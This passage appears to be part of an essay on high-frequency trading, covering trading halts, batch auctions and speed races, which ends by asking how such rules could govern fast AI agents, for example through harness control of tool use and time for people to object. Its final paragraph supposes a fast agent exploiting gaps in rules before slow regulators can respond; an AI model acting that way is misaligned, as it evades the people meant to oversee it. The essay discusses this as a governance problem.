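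A trading halt may be useful even at machine speed. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic safeguard in Chicago paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Five seconds was too short for people to investigate anything, so the pause probably helped by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another. But some individual shares went on to trade for a penny or for $100,000. Current rules for individual shares combine machine and human timescales. If a share's price stays stuck at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

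Critics think halts can make a fall worse because traders rush to sell before an expected halt. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had twice closed the market for the day. The second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, so traders had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed after the first pause. This is stronger evidence against setting thresholds so close together than against giving people time to think.

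### Trading in batches

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more radical change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They blame the race for speed on the fact that exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose ten equally fast traders see the same news, and one of them has an offer on the exchange that is now too cheap. That trader tries to cancel it while the other nine try to buy. With N traders, the owner of the offer loses the race with probability

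(N − 1)/N

or 90% in this case. Traders protect themselves by offering everyone slightly worse prices.

Their main evidence comes from two investments that both track the S&P 500, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one moved, a fast trader could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 by 2011. Competition had raised the speed needed to profit from them, but the typical profit from each one hardly changed. They estimated the total at about $75 million a year for this one pair.

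They suggest that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Being faster by an amount δ would then matter only when news arrived in the last δ of a period of length τ, a share of

δ/τ

For an advantage of 100 microseconds and a period of a tenth of a second, that is 0.1% of the time. Even then, several traders who wanted the same cheap share would have to bid against each other, and the share would go to the highest bidder.

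Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill later measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. A typical large stock had about one race a minute, most often lasting 5 to 10 microseconds, and races accounted for around 20% of trading volume. The paper estimates that the races cost about 0.5 basis points of all trading, or 50 cents per $10,000 traded, which adds up to roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

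So the total saving is large, but an ordinary investor would hardly notice their share of it. Trading in batches also has drawbacks. Someone who buys in one market and sells in another to limit their risk would have to wait to learn whether both trades had gone through. Traders might also hold back their orders until the last moment. If only one exchange used batches, its prices could lag behind those on other exchanges. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders every few seconds for years, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

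Rule 611 was another obstacle in the United States. A tenth of a second is over 140 times IEX's total delay, so an exchange could hardly call it de minimis. The SEC now accepts that the rule may have pushed exchanges towards matching orders by price and time of arrival. Abolishing the rule would make batches easier to try.

### How far this is a precedent for AI agents

Trading programs are a poor model for a fast mind. They react quickly, but they don't get impatient or bored. During a 15-minute halt they have no trades to make, whereas a brain-like AGI at k = 1,000 would do ten days' worth of thinking. The rules also bind them from outside. A program can't avoid the delay created by 38 miles of fibre, so the SEC never had to ask whether the program valued waiting. The case is therefore little help in choosing an agent's values, but more useful for working out how people might write the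 rules around it.

In its IEX decision, the SEC asked what "immediately" was meant to achieve and kept the number in guidance that its staff could revise. A rule that an agent must allow people "reasonable time to object" could work the same way, with separate figures for different kinds of decision. Batching could also help. If several agents compete for one manager's approval, the manager could review all their requests once an hour, so that no agent gains by asking first.

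Both methods depend on someone controlling a point that others must pass through. Every order on an exchange goes through the exchange's computers, and the SEC can refuse to approve the exchange's rules. A harness can similarly control an agent's use of tools, but nobody controls a single point that everything agents do across the internet must pass through.

Regulators also work at human speed, so a fast agent that found a gap in a rule would have the same advantage as the offender waiting for a slow court. IEX applied in August 2015 and got its answer 301 days later, in June 2016.
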